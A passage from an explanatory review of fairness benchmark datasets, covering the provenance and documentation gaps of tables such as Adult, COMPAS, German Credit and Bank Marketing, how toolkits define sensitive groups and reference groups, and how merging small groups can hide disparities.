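Hirzel and Feffer tested the suite with XGBoost, a popular classifier that combines many decision trees, but didn't compare any interventions. The disparate impact of XGBoost's predictions broadly followed that of the data. On a couple of tables, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 100%, which they attribute to overfitting. Such tables leave no difference in error rates between groups for an intervention to reduce, so a rule like OpenML-CC18's against tables that are too easy would be useful.

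Hirzel and Feffer conclude that future papers should ideally use at least 20 datasets. None of the 324 publications in the 2022 survey comes close to this. Hirzel and Feffer don't derive the number from a calculation of how many datasets a reliable ranking needs, and it is also the size of their own suite. Their advice is better understood as a call for much larger comparisons, rather than as a threshold.

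### Does the table have to involve a decision?

The argument for including the *Titanic* dataset is that an intervention operates only on numbers, labels and groups, whatever the subject of the table. If a method fails on a table with 118 rows, or widens a gap when one group is very small, that is a fact about the method whether the rows describe borrowers or passengers. Using more tables also makes it harder for researchers to select only those on which a favoured method does well.

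The argument against using the *Titanic* dataset is that a gap between groups isn't unfair merely because someone can compute it. Suppose an intervention gives men and women on the ship the same predicted chance of survival. This makes nobody safer, and it makes the predictions less accurate because women were much more likely to survive. In lending, however, a favourable prediction can help a person get a loan, so it makes sense to ask whether lenders should distribute loans differently.

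Most of the other tables fall somewhere in between. Nursery schools do have to rank applicants, so the nursery table is less odd than it looks, and Fabris and colleagues group it with other application processes. A dating service could use predicted matches to decide whom to introduce, but the sensitive attribute describes a pair rather than a person, and it isn't obvious that same-race and mixed-race pairs should have equal rates of predicted matches. In medical tables, equal rates of diagnosis would be a mistake if a disease is more common in one group, but equal error rates could be a sensible aim. Fabris and colleagues report that fairness research on health usually seeks similar performance across groups.

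The choice of prediction target matters as much as the choice of dataset. Le Quy and colleagues use the Law School dataset to predict who will pass the bar exam, which could plausibly inform admissions. Hirzel and Feffer use it to predict whether a student's undergraduate grades were above a cut-off, which a law school would already know when the student applied. A list of dataset names therefore can't establish relevance, because relevance also depends on what is predicted and for what purpose.

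Returning to the standard tables would not solve the problem either. Fabris and colleagues consider the COMPAS and German Credit tasks realistic but Adult's contrived, because predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars has little social use. Researchers can also draw overly broad conclusions from a realistic task. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025) uses widely known datasets to represent whole contexts, with COMPAS representing recidivism prediction and German Credit representing finance. German Credit covers one bank's customers from the 1970s, so it provides little evidence about finance in general.

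Weerts and colleagues take the strictest position. They write that availability often seems to guide how fairness benchmarks are built, and they "cannot endorse using existing benchmark tasks to claim progress in fairness research". In their view, researchers may still use the datasets to study optimization algorithms but should say clearly that this isn't fairness research. They want new tasks with a realistic application and measures that suit it, and they admit that collecting the data could take years.

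Researchers who favor a wide range of tables and those who favor tables tied to a specific decision are mostly defending different claims. A wide range of tables can support the claim that a method reduces a particular gap under many conditions. Showing that the method makes lending or sentencing fairer requires a table tied to that decision and a reason for preferring one measure over another. Papers that report a single average over credit, recidivism and *Titanic* data blur this distinction. Reporting results for each table separately would avoid the problem.

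Synthetic data may be better than an unrelated real table for researchers who only want to test an algorithm under varied conditions. Angelozzi and Arcolezi use a generator called BiasOnDemand to create six configurations covering imbalance, historical bias and measurement bias. This lets them change one source of bias at a time, which is not possible with a real table such as *Titanic*. However, researchers choose how difficult the synthetic data is, and they may not think to include complications found in real tables. Angelozzi and Arcolezi adjusted the settings until the fairness measures showed strong bias, so their synthetic results describe severe cases.

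Legast and colleagues recommend that researchers treat choosing a dataset as a meaningful part of their work and justify the choice. Researchers could do this by explaining what the decision is, whom it affects and what a favourable prediction would give those people, or by stating that they use the dataset only to test the algorithm. Citing earlier users of the dataset doesn't justify choosing it.

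## Where the tables came from and what their pages do not say

Researchers who justify their choice of dataset still depend on other people's records of what it contains. Fabris and colleagues find these records so poor that they think fairness research as a whole has a "documentation debt". The term is adapted from "technical debt" in software, which is the extra work that developers create for later by working quickly instead of well. Other researchers had already applied the idea to single training sets too large to document afterwards, and Fabris and colleagues extended it to all the datasets a field uses.

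"Algorithmic Fairness Datasets: the Story so Far" divides the documentation debt of fairness datasets into opacity and sparsity. A dataset is opaque if its documentation is poor, which leads people to misunderstand or misuse it. Information is sparse if it exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. For example, a 2019 report showed that sex can't be reliably recovered from German Credit, yet researchers kept using it as a sensitive attribute. A 2020 paper presented a collection of face images as only the second with race labels, when at least four others existed.

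To reduce the documentation debt, Fabris and colleagues wrote a short, standardized description of each dataset they surveyed and contacted the creators and other people who knew the data well. They received feedback from 79 of them, so a good deal of information evidently exists outside the published pages.

When a table's OpenML page is missing information, anyone can look some of it up in the original source, but only the person who uploaded the table can explain choices they made and didn't write down. If no page names a source or an author, the missing information may be lost.

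### Adult

Adult comes from the US Current Population Survey of March 1994, in which trained interviewers questioned people who had agreed to take part. Fairlearn's *acs income* gives the exact source as the survey's annual social and economic supplement. The University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, a copy of the notes at UCI, lists the Census Bureau as the original owner. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics donated the table to UCI in May 1996.

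Becker kept only people over 16 who had an income above 100 dollars, worked at least one hour a week and had a survey weight above 1. Adult is therefore a sample of working people, not of adults in general. OpenML's descriptions give the four conditions as abbreviations such as "AGI>100" and omit the number of people Becker removed, which the Census Bureau's files should show. They also don't explain why ten people have the employment class "Never-worked" in a table where everyone is recorded as working at least one hour a week.

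The first version of *adult* (Kohavi and Becker, 2014) on OpenML has the identifier 179. Before the upload, someone had grouped age, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses into five codes each, from 0 to 4. The description includes a warning that this isn't the original table, but it omits the cut-offs. Researchers may therefore be unable to compare people under and over 25.

The cut-offs are recoverable, however. The lowest age code covers 9,627 people, so if the codes run from young to old, a researcher can find the first cut-off by sorting the ages in an unaltered copy and counting off the youngest 9,627. Starting with the unaltered copy would still be easier. IBM's *Source code for lale.lib.aif360.datasets*, which contains the loading functions for Hirzel and Feffer's suite, links its Adult function to entry 179.

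The second version, *adult* (Kohavi and Becker, 2015), has the identifier 1590. It combines UCI's training and test files and leaves the numerical columns intact. No column shows which file a row came from, so anyone who wants the original split has to get it from UCI.

The second version also includes an explanation of *fnlwgt*, the survey weight, whose precise meaning Fabris and colleagues found unclear. According to the donor's note, people with similar demographic characteristics should have similar weights, but only within the same state. Adult has no state column, so users can't tell which weights are comparable.

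OpenML has several more copies of Adult:

- OpenML has one with only the 32,561 training rows, which came from another repository.
- Entry 43898 has 48,790 rows because someone removed 52 duplicates, according to MaRDI portal (2022), a German catalogue of mathematical research data. In a survey of this size, two identical rows may describe two different people.
- One OpenML copy has no missing values and 42 countries of birth, compared with 41 in version 2. Probably the marker for a missing value became a country.
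- OpenML's *Adult-Census-Income* (2023) has lost the comparison signs from Becker's conditions, so that "AGI>100" has become "AGI100".

These details explain some of the different row counts in published comparisons. Version 2 has 48,842 rows, and 3,620 of them have missing values. Removing those leaves 45,222, the number in Han and colleagues' experiments. The count in FairGround is 32,560, one fewer than in the training file, and Simson and colleagues don't explain the difference.

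### Law school admissions

The law school table in Hirzel and Feffer's suite is OpenML entry 43890, *Law School Admissions (Binarized)*. Its whole description is four sentences long. The data is a survey of US law students from 1991, taken from the R package fairml. Someone replaced the undergraduate grade average with a yes-or-no target for whether the average is above 3, and reduced race to white and non-white.

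The description doesn't name the Law School Admission Council. The name appears in fairml's *Law School Admission Council data*, which also explains the columns. The omission is minor, since that page is one click away.

IBM attributes the yes-or-no target to "the OpenML contributors" without naming them. The OpenML pages list Florian Pfisterer as the uploader of two different tables with the same misspelled name, *law-school-admission-bianry* (2022). Pfisterer uploaded the first on 30 May and the second on 1 June.

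| | 30 May | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 20,800 | 20,800 |
| Undergraduate grade average still a feature | Yes | No |
| Values in the race column | 2 | 5 |
| Race column according to the description | White, non-white | White, non-white |

The May table includes the grade average as an input, and the target is whether that average is above 3, so a classifier can be right every time by learning one cut-off. The June table fixes this, but its race column has five values again, so the description is now wrong and nobody has corrected it.

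Lale's notes on entry 43890 list six numerical and five categorical features. This matches the May table, since the June table has only five numerical features. The loading function returns the features unchanged, so users of the suite apparently get both the grade average and the target made from it. Such a leak could account for some of the perfect scores that Hirzel and Feffer attribute to overfitting.

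None of these pages explains the cut-off of 3, and only the uploader could explain it. It is also unclear why the row counts differ. FairGround's two law school tables have 22,407 and 18,692 rows, while the one in fairml has 20,800. The original study should make it possible to work out who is missing from each table.

A function in AI Fairness 360 loads a law school table with another target, a standardized first-year grade average. By default, it also records anyone of unknown gender as female.

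### The longitudinal survey

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected the data in entry 43892, and Komiyama and colleagues prepared a version of it for a 2018 paper. The developers of the fairml package then prepared it differently, and they list their changes in a documentation page, *national.longitudinal.survey*. For instance, they kept height, weight, race, partner and family size, as well as the incomes for 1996 and 2006 as alternative targets. Someone then made a yes-or-no target from one of the incomes and put the table on OpenML. The MaRDI portal's *national-longitudinal-survey-binary* (2022) dates the upload to 30 May 2022 and has "No author found" in place of a name.

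Lale's documentation calls the table the National Longitudinal Survey for the Youth, "also known as" the University of Michigan Health and Retirement Study. These are separate surveys. The Michigan study follows Americans over 50, while this table includes respondents' scores on an armed forces entrance test and the number of illegal acts they had committed. Both fairml and OpenML list the Bureau of Labor Statistics as the source, so the mistake is in Lale's notes and doesn't affect the data, but it could mislead someone who copies the notes into a paper.

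The year of the target is less certain, but it is probably 1996. According to the description in OpenML's *national-longitudinal-survey-binary* (2022), the target is whether income in 1990 was above 1.7 (17,000 dollars in fairml's units). But the target column is named *income96gt17*, and the table includes income for 1996 and not for 1990. Anyone can check the year by comparing the target with the 1996 column.

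The target's year matters because several features, including job type and education, date from 1990. If the target is also from 1990, a classifier estimates people's income from their circumstances that year. If it is from 1996, the classifier predicts income six years ahead, which is harder and might support different decisions.

As in the May law school table, the column that reveals the target is still in the OpenML entry. Lale's function removes it, but the OpenML description doesn't warn people who download the table directly. Less importantly, the race column has 20 values according to fairml's documentation and 29 according to OpenML. Opening fairml's copy would resolve the discrepancy, but only whoever made the target knows why they chose 17,000 dollars.

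### Heart disease

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* dataset combines patient records from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The records have 76 columns, but published experiments use only 14. The target runs from 0 (no heart disease) to 4. Researchers using the Cleveland records usually combine 1 to 4 into a single label for disease.

The table in Hirzel and Feffer's suite is entry 43398, which covers 303 patients from Cleveland and has two labels. Lale's metadata gives 1 as the favourable label. Under UCI's coding, that would make heart disease the favourable outcome. So either someone reversed the labels before they reached OpenML, or Lale's metadata is wrong.

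A figure in Lale's notes suggests that the labels were reversed. The reference group is people aged up to 54, and the disparate impact is 0.589, so label 1 is about 59% as common among older patients as among younger ones. Heart disease usually becomes more common with age, so 1 probably means healthy. This evidence is indirect, but comparing the rows with UCI's Cleveland file would confirm the reversal or rule it out.

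OpenML already had a better-documented copy. In *cleveland* (Janosi, 2014), the target still runs from 0 to 4, and the entry lists both a creator and a contributor. A third copy, described in MaRDI portal's *heart-c* (2014), has an unknown source and labels the patients P and N, for positive and negative. Here "positive" means only the more common label in the original table. The letters are easy to misread because a positive result in medicine normally means that the patient has the disease.

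### Bank Marketing

The UCI Machine Learning Repository offers four files under the name Bank Marketing. The table below combines details from its *Bank Marketing* page with row counts from FairGround.

| File | Rows | Features | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank-additional-full | 41,188 | 20 | Calls from May 2008 to November 2010 |
| bank-additional | 4,119 | 20 | Random 10% of the file above |
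| bank-full | 45,211 | 16 | Older version with fewer features |
| bank | 4,521 | 16 | Random 10% of bank-full |

UCI lists 17 inputs for the two older files, but that count includes the target. The newer full file has more features but 4,023 fewer rows than the older full file, and UCI's page gives no reason for this. While annotating datasets for FairGround, Simson and colleagues noticed that people use the same name for all four files, so they recorded each variant separately.

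OpenML's main copy, *bank-marketing* (Cortez and Moro, 2015), has ID 1461 and the same number of rows as bank-full. Its columns are named V1 to V16 instead of "age", "job" and so on. The real names are in a numbered list in the description, so a person can match them to the columns, but a program can't reliably. Lale's developers typed the 16 names into their code by hand.

Eleven days later the same person uploaded a second *bank-marketing* (Cortez and Moro, 2015), a 10% sample of the first. OpenML treats it as version 2, so a researcher who assumes that a higher version number means a better table would get a tenth of the data. A third upload, OpenML's *bank-marketing* (2023), has V-numbered columns again, but its description includes neither an author nor the list of column names. Anyone using it has to find the column names in the first entry or at UCI.

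UCI's page isn't entirely reliable either. It lists a column called *day_of_week*, but the matching column on OpenML has 31 different values, and the older description defines it as the day of the month. UCI also marks three columns as incomplete, while OpenML counts no missing values because the table uses "unknown" or −1 instead of empty cells. Code that removes rows with missing values would therefore remove none from entry 1461.

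### What the FairGround annotators left out

Simson and colleagues traced the history of many more tables when they built FairGround. They started with the 37 tabular classification datasets in Fabris and colleagues' survey and added Folktables, a set of newer tables from the American Community Survey. They excluded 11 datasets because the data wasn't public or had restricted access, and another 18 because they couldn't work out how they were made or because the data didn't suit a fairness comparison.

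| Dataset | Excluded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin dosage | 4 | No sensitive attributes in the available files |
| COMPAS | 4 | Unclear processing in three; the fourth is a file of raw scores |
| Cancer cases and deaths | 3 | Totals for states, not data on individuals |
| 2016 presidential polls | 2 | No sensitive attributes |
| FICO credit scores | 2 | Group statistics; unclear differences between versions |
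| FIFA 20 football players | 1 | Unclear sensitive attribute and target |
| Pima diabetes | 1 | Unclear sensitive attribute |
| US Census 1990 | 1 | Unclear or unsuitable task |

Most of these datasets would be unsuitable even if they were well documented. Poor documentation is clearly the main problem for only four: three versions of COMPAS and the second version of the FICO scores. One of the COMPAS versions came from Kaggle, and the other two each appeared in a single paper. Simson and colleagues couldn't tell how these three differed from the files ProPublica published, so they kept the originals. Their creators may still know, but until they publish the steps they took, nobody can fully repeat an experiment that used one of these versions.

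The other cases also show how information disappears as people copy and reuse data. The original warfarin study recorded patients' demographic details, but the files available to Simson and colleagues didn't include them. An earlier paper on the football players filled such a gap by using a neural network to guess nationality from names. Another review referred to 25 selected columns from the 1990 census without listing them.

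Some OpenML tables are even less well documented. MaRDI portal's *mbagrade* (2014) describes a table of 61 rows with the note "Source: Unknown - Date unknown". OpenML's *mbagrade* (2014) lists sex as one of its three columns, so someone searching the site for fairness data could easily find it. Judging by the name, the target is business students' grades. The uploader split them at the mean and labelled the lower ones "positive", so anyone who takes "positive" to mean favourable would treat low grades as the better outcome. The description refers to an earlier version for the original numbers. Unless that version is better documented, nobody can find out which students these were.

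### Countries, licences and consent

Simson and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the datasets in FairGround come from the United States. Their table of countries lists 28 American datasets, but its entries add up to 47, three more than the corpus contains. Counting the 44 datasets individually gives 25 from the United States, or 57%, which is close to the reported share.

The percentage also depends on whether variants of a dataset are counted separately. Ten of the 25 American datasets are from Folktables, which supplies five tasks in two sizes each. Counting each source once gives 22 sources, ten of them American and three synthetic. Portugal's six datasets come from two sources, Bank Marketing and Student Performance.

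The country recorded for the heart disease dataset is also doubtful. FairGround lists Hungary, Switzerland and the United States, which fits UCI's full set of records. But FairGround's table has 303 rows, the size of the Cleveland data alone. If it contains only Cleveland patients, FairGround's geographically diverse collection has two American tables, although it is meant to include no country twice.

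Licences are better documented, though not consistently. Of the 44 datasets, 32 have permissive licences. Simson and colleagues found no licence for six, including all three COMPAS files, and entered "NA" for a seventh, a Chicago police list. The other five have their own terms or copyright notices. FairGround's software downloads each table from its original source instead of redistributing it, which avoids some legal uncertainty.

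The same data can also have different licences in different places. OpenML gives "Public" for both main versions of Adult and a public-domain dedication for *Adult-Census-Income*. FairGround lists a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution. A researcher who credits the donors satisfies all three, but someone who relies on the public-domain label might omit the attribution that the Creative Commons licence requires.

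A licence sets the terms for reusing a table but doesn't show whether the people in it agreed to be included. Adult has the clearest record of consent because its respondents chose to answer a government survey, though they didn't specifically agree to decades of machine-learning experiments. Neither UCI's nor OpenML's page for Bank Marketing has information on whether the bank's customers consented to the publication of their data.

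COMPAS raises a more serious problem. ProPublica compiled it from court, jail and prison records, matching people by name and date of birth. Fabris and colleagues warn that the files contain obvious identifiers alongside race and criminal history, so defendants can be identified without effort. The heart disease records also once contained patients' names and social security numbers. UCI's page says these were "recently removed" and replaced with dummy values, but it doesn't give a date.

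## How columns are turned into sensitive attributes

Even when a table's source is well documented, someone has to decide which people to compare. They pick a column, sort its values into groups, usually name one group as the reference, and decide what to do with small groups. Toolkits come with many of these choices already made, and the choices differ between toolkits.

### Which column counts

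The table below compares three sets of labels. The Lale labels come from IBM's code, with the reference group in brackets. For the R package fairml, Scutari (2023) lists sensitive attributes without reference groups. The FairGround entries are the attributes in the scenarios from Simson and colleagues' ready-made collections. An algorithm picked those scenarios because interventions performed differently on them, so FairGround may contain other attributes for the same dataset.

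| Dataset | Lale | fairml | FairGround collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race (White), sex (male) | Sex, race, age | Race |
| Bank Marketing, older full file | Age (25 or over) | Age, marital status | Age |
| COMPAS, two-year file | Sex (female), race (Caucasian) | Sex, race, age | Age |
| Communities and Crime | Black share of residents (up to 0.06) | Black share, foreign-born share | Asian share, share of young people |
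| German Credit | Sex and marital status (male), age (26 or over) | Not in Scutari's list, but the package's copy has a gender column | Foreign worker |

All three agree on race in Adult and on age in Bank Marketing. For the other three datasets, no attribute appears in every column. Fairlearn is not in the table because its loading functions leave the choice to the user, who passes a sensitive column to each fairness measure separately.

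Papers don't always name the column they treat as sensitive. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson and colleagues searched each paper, its appendices and any code they could find. For 23 of 262 experiments, they still couldn't work out which attributes the researchers had treated as sensitive.

Most interventions handle only one sensitive attribute at a time, so researchers using a dataset with several must choose which to use and whether to combine them. FairGround's experiments use each attribute alone. They also use each pair combined if the dataset has fewer than four sensitive attributes, a limit that keeps the number of scenarios manageable. Combining attributes can change the size of a gap considerably, so anyone publishing a figure needs to state which attributes it covers. IBM's notes give a disparate impact of 0.75 for *credit-g*, OpenML's copy of German Credit,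 and list sex and age as sensitive attributes. But the ratio for the sex column alone is 0.648 ÷ 0.723, or about 0.90. The 0.75 must therefore involve age, but the notes don't specify whether age was used alone or combined with sex.

### Attributes that the tables lack

Researchers can only choose sensitive attributes from the columns a dataset contains. To find out which protected attributes are missing, Simson and colleagues compiled a list from six international human rights documents, US lending law and EU hiring law. They sorted the attributes into seven categories and looked for each category in 36 tabular datasets and in 233 experiments that used them.

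None of the 36 datasets has a column on religion, belief or opinion, although all eight legal sources protect religion. Three datasets have columns on disability or health conditions, but none of the experiments used those columns as sensitive attributes. More datasets include socioeconomic status, but researchers seldom use it. A few experiments used attributes that are not in any of the legal sources, such as alcohol consumption and body-mass index.

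Privacy law partly explains the lack of data on religion and disability. The EU's data protection regulation restricts the use of data on religion and health, and US law limits what employers may ask about disability. Political decisions also affect which data is available. For example, US law requires mortgage lenders to disclose data about applicants, partly to expose discrimination, but this data doesn't include religion.

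Race is a poor substitute for religion. Simson and colleagues point out that the US government classifies people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so a comparison of white and non-white applicants could miss discrimination against many Muslims.

Datasets often include data on wealth, but researchers generally don't treat it as a sensitive attribute. Income is the target in Adult, and wealth is usually an ordinary feature in credit tables. Simson and colleagues suggest that people tend to see wealth as earned, which makes differences between rich and poor look less like discrimination. One exception is the nursery school table, for which FairGround uses the parents' occupation together with a column on finances as sensitive attributes.

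Most of this evidence comes from papers published up to June 2021. Simson and colleagues also checked fairness papers from two 2023 conferences, covering images and text as well as tables. They found isolated experiments on disability, property and sexual orientation, but still none on religion. A method that ranks first in the existing comparisons has therefore been tested on sex, race and age. It is unknown whether it would do equally well for religious minorities, which may be much smaller groups.

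### The sex column in German Credit

A column can also lack the information that researchers extract from it. German Credit records sex only in a column that combines it with marital status. The original documentation assigns each code in that column to either men or women, so sex appears to be derivable from the code. *german dataset*, the source code of an older loader in AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), converts codes A91, A93 and A94 to "male" and A92 and A95 to "female".

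However, the original documentation is wrong. In 2019 Ulrike Grömping published a report correcting the dataset, and a corrected version is available from the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *South German Credit* (2019). It draws on several German-language sources and describes the coding errors in the older version as severe. According to its notes, single men and non-single women share code 2, so sex cannot be recovered from the column. The code table also omits widowed women from all the female categories.

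The error affects credit-g. Code 2 evidently corresponds to A92, which appears in credit-g as "female div/dep/mar". The 310 people with this label are therefore a mixture of women and single men. The 548 people labelled "male single" can't be the single men, since those have code 2. The corrected notes also mention more than one female category, but credit-g has only one, so some of the 690 people labelled male are probably women.

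The base rates in OpenML's counts, 64.8% for the group labelled women and 72.3% for the group labelled men, therefore compare two mixed groups that also differ in marital status. The true gap between the sexes could be larger, smaller or reversed. Switching to the corrected dataset doesn't help, because it has the same shared code. The only remedy is to stop using sex as a sensitive attribute in this dataset.

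Many researchers have still used sex as an attribute in German Credit. In the corpus of Simson and colleagues, ten of the 22 papers with this dataset reported extracting sex or gender. Some papers in that corpus are older than the correction, but Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex in German Credit.

Software makes the mistake easy to repeat:

- Lale's metadata for credit-g uses the three "male" values as the reference group. Following earlier papers, as Hirzel and Feffer did where possible, keeps results comparable but also preserves errors.
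- A loader in AIF360 downloads credit-g from OpenML and makes "male" the privileged value of a sex column.
- The manual page for fairml's copy, R Documentation's *German Credit Data*, explains that its gender column comes from the original one "by dropping the personal status information".
- Another R package, fairmodels, uses a copy from Kaggle. Its manual page, R Documentation's *german {fairmodels}*, describes sex as the protected group.
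- A third, called fairness, has a column named "Female" in its modified copy, *germancredit*.

The problem also affects maintained software. RDocumentation (2025) lists the German Credit data in fairml version 0.9, published in April 2025. FairGround's collections avoid the problem by using age or foreign-worker status as the sensitive attribute in their German Credit scenarios.

An experiment with the faulty column can still test the algorithm, as one on the *Titanic* dataset can, but it can't support a claim that the method makes lending fairer to women. A reader who sees "German Credit (sex)" in a results table has no reason to suspect the fault unless the authors mention it.

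### Turning numbers into groups

Columns such as age need a cut-off before most interventions can use them. Lale's reference (privileged) group starts at 26 in German Credit and at 25 in Bank Marketing, so a 25-year-old is privileged only in Bank Marketing. AIF360 is inconsistent even within German Credit, since the documentation of its main loader puts people over 25 in the privileged group, while the loader that downloads credit-g also includes those aged exactly 25. Both cite earlier research for the cut-off.

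Such a small shift may not matter much in a large table, but in one with 1,000 rows it can move a noticeable share of the younger group. If a paper describes its groups only as "young" and "old", readers cannot tell which version it used.

Researchers who use Bank Marketing differ more widely. Among nine papers, Simson and colleagues found three ways of dividing age into two groups. One puts people aged 25 to 59 in one group and everyone younger or older in the other. This makes sense if employers or banks favour people of working age, but it doesn't compare younger adults with older ones. One paper also put 60-year-olds in the middle group. Another didn't mention any grouping, so Simson and colleagues had to assume that it used the most common one. These choices can affect which classifier looks fairest.

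In Communities and Crime, each row describes a community instead of a person, and one column gives the share of its residents who are Black. Lale replaces that column with a yes-or-no column, *blackgt6pct*, which is "yes" if the value is above 0.06. This cut-off discards a lot of information, because a community just above it counts the same as one where almost everyone is Black. FairGround lists the dataset in an ordinary and an "unnormalized" version, so the numbers in the ordinary one are presumably rescaled. If OpenML's copy is rescaled too, 0.06 does not necessarily mean 6% of residents, despite the new column's name.

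The methods in fairml don't need a cut-off. Scutari first uses the sensitive attributes to predict every other feature and keeps only the residuals, the part of each feature that those predictions leave unexplained. A linear model then predicts the target from the residuals and the sensitive attributes together. A penalty shrinks the weights on the sensitive attributes until their share of the variation in the predictions is no more than a chosen limit, r:

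share = variance due to the sensitive attributes ÷ total variance of the predictions

At r = 0 the sensitive attributes have no influence on the predictions, and at r = 1 there is no restriction. Age can stay in years, the Black share can stay a proportion, and the model can include several attributes at once. However, a straight-line relationship may miss some patterns. For example, if a bank treats both its youngest and oldest customers badly, the average effect of an extra year of age could be close to zero.

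### Choosing the reference group

In Adult, Lale's reference groups are white people and men. In COMPAS, the table of credit card defaults, both halves of Student Performance and the *Titanic* data, the reference group for sex is women or girls.

"Privileged" can mean the group that society generally favours or the group that has the favourable label more often in a particular table. The second meaning fits the *Titanic*, where women were much more likely to survive. The distinction hardly matters in the credit card table, because the disparate impact given in IBM's notes is 0.957, which is close to equal.

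In a comment in Lale's source code, IBM's programmers describe the privileged status of women in the COMPAS data as an "odd finding". Women have the favourable label more often in the data, but the COMPAS software predicted worse outcomes for them than for men once other factors were taken into account. The programmers kept women as the privileged group, partly because AIF360 did the same, and described the choice as "potentially worthy of revisiting". Someone who loads the data through Lale receives only the designation and won't see the comment without reading the source code.

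The choice of privileged group matters most for disparate impact, because swapping the groups inverts the ratio. A researcher who checks only whether the ratio is above 0.8 could then miss a large gap.

FairGround takes a more mechanical approach. When it converts a dataset to two groups, by default it divides the values of a sensitive attribute into a majority and a minority. This avoids a judgement about who is privileged, but the larger group is not always better off. In credit-g, foreign workers are the majority, with 963 of the 1,000 people recorded as such. A German bank in the 1970s is unlikely to have had so few other borrowers, and the dataset has coding errors elsewhere, so the two labels may well be swapped. Simson and colleagues describe their annotations as defaults that users can change, and users should probably check this column before accepting the default.

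### What happens to small groups

Race in COMPAS has six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson and colleagues examined how researchers handled these categories in 69 papers that used the dataset. They could reconstruct the treatment of race in 59 papers (85.5%) and found eight strategies.

| Treatment of race | Papers |
|---|---|
| Discards people from some groups | 38 |
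| Keeps everyone but merges some groups | 20 |
| Keeps all six groups | 1 |
| Not enough information | 10 |

The most common strategy was to keep only African-American and Caucasian defendants. Of the 59 papers, 53 ended up with two groups. Only the one paper that left the column unchanged had Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. Simson and colleagues also found that few papers describe how they handle sensitive attributes, and even fewer justify it.

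The count probably understates the variety. Researchers use several COMPAS files, and the study ignored those differences to compare the strategies on equal terms. It also didn't record how the papers treated sex or age.

A single setting in a loading function can determine whether a researcher merges racial groups or drops some of them. By default, Lale's function for the COMPAS file on violent reoffending returns all six racial groups and marks Caucasian defendants as the reference group. A fairness measure that uses this metadata compares Caucasian defendants with everyone else combined, which in effect merges the other five groups. With the preprocessing option on, the function instead removes Asian, Hispanic and Native American defendants and those in the "Other" category. The comparison group is still labelled "Not Caucasian", although it then contains only African-American defendants.

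With the first option, a researcher measures the gap between white defendants and all others, and with the second, the gap between white and Black defendants. Two papers could therefore use the same function and both report results for "COMPAS, race" but measure different gaps.

### How merging hides a gap

When two groups are merged, the new rate is the average of the old ones, weighted by size. Suppose that a classifier gives a favourable prediction to 30% of a group of 800 people and to 60% of a group of 200:

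merged rate = (800 × 0.30 + 200 × 0.60) ÷ 1,000 = (240 + 120) ÷ 1,000 = 36%

The result is close to the larger group's rate and does not show that the smaller group's rate is twice as high. A reference group in the same example has a rate of 40%.

| Comparison with the reference group | Rate | Difference | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged group | 36% | 4 points | 0.90 |
| Group of 800 | 30% | 10 points | 0.75 |
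| Group of 200 | 60% | −20 points | 1.50 |

After two of the three groups are merged, the ratio is 0.90, which is above the common threshold of 0.8, so the classifier seems acceptable. But the ratio for the group of 800 on its own is below 0.8. Merging also reduces the demographic parity difference from 0.30 (0.60 − 0.30) to 0.04.

Merging groups can also make an intervention look successful when it has widened the gap between them. To raise the merged rate from 36% to 40%, an intervention needs 40 more favourable predictions. If all of them go to the group of 200, that group's rate rises from 60% to 80%, while the group of 800 stays at 30%. The measured demographic parity difference falls to zero, but the gap between the two merged groups grows from 30 points to 50. This can happen because the method receives only the merged column, so it isn't constrained in how it divides the added predictions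 between the two groups.

Discarding the group of 200 would avoid this error, and the researcher would see the full 10-point gap between the group of 800 and the reference group. But the experiment would provide no evidence about the people left out, and the classifier would not be trained on their records. If someone later used the method on real applicants, the applicants would still include people from the discarded group.

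### The case for two groups

Researchers reduce a column to two groups partly because many interventions accept only two. A comparison that kept six racial groups would have to exclude those interventions. Simson and colleagues suspect that this restriction and the convenience of ranking methods on a two-group problem explain most of the simplification. Researchers also sometimes merge groups to protect privacy, since a person in a very small group may be easy to identify.

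Small groups also give unreliable estimates. If a group has n members in the test set and the underlying rate of favourable predictions is p, the typical random error in the observed rate is roughly:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a 40% rate is about 1 percentage point for a group of 2,000 people and 11 points for a group of 20. Measures that use the true labels are even less stable. If only five of the 20 people have the favourable label, changing the prediction for one of them moves the true positive rate by 20 points.

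Keeping many small groups is also a problem for measures that subtract the lowest group rate from the highest. Even if a classifier treats all groups alike, some small groups will usually have high rates by chance and others low ones. The measured gap therefore tends to grow with the number of groups, and an intervention may seem to fail because of noise it couldn't have removed.

Scutari faces the same problem even though his models accept any number of groups. In an example with the US survey of young people, he merges racial categories with few members before fitting the model. So interventions that handle more than two groups would reduce the need for merging but wouldn't eliminate it.

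These are good reasons to treat results for small groups with caution, but weaker reasons to remove the groups from the data, because readers can at least see from a wide margin of error how little the experiment established. Simson and colleagues accept that there is "no easy way around" the instability and ask for fairness measures with something like a confidence interval. They also want researchers who describe a method for two groups, supposedly to simplify the notation, to state whether it works for more.

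In many cases, researchers could meet the software's two-group requirement without losing the original groups. They can save the full column before merging its values, give the intervention the two-group version, and use the original for evaluation, since a fairness measure needs only the predictions and each person's group. In the invented example above, this would reveal the growing gap. FairGround already records how many groups each sensitive attribute had before the conversion, although a count doesn't show what happened to the people in them.

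## How the target and the remaining columns are prepared

Once the groups are defined, a numeric target has to be converted into two labels, and one label of any target has to be marked as favourable. The features may include missing values, names, or columns that reveal the target. Loading functions handle much of this by default, but a few of their defaults are wrong.

### Setting the threshold

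To turn a number into two labels, a researcher chooses a threshold t:

label = 1 if the value is above t, and 0 otherwise

In Adult, the threshold t is 50,000 dollars, so incomes of 51,000 and 500,000 get the same label. The threshold also determines each group's base rate, and therefore the size of the gap that an intervention has to close.

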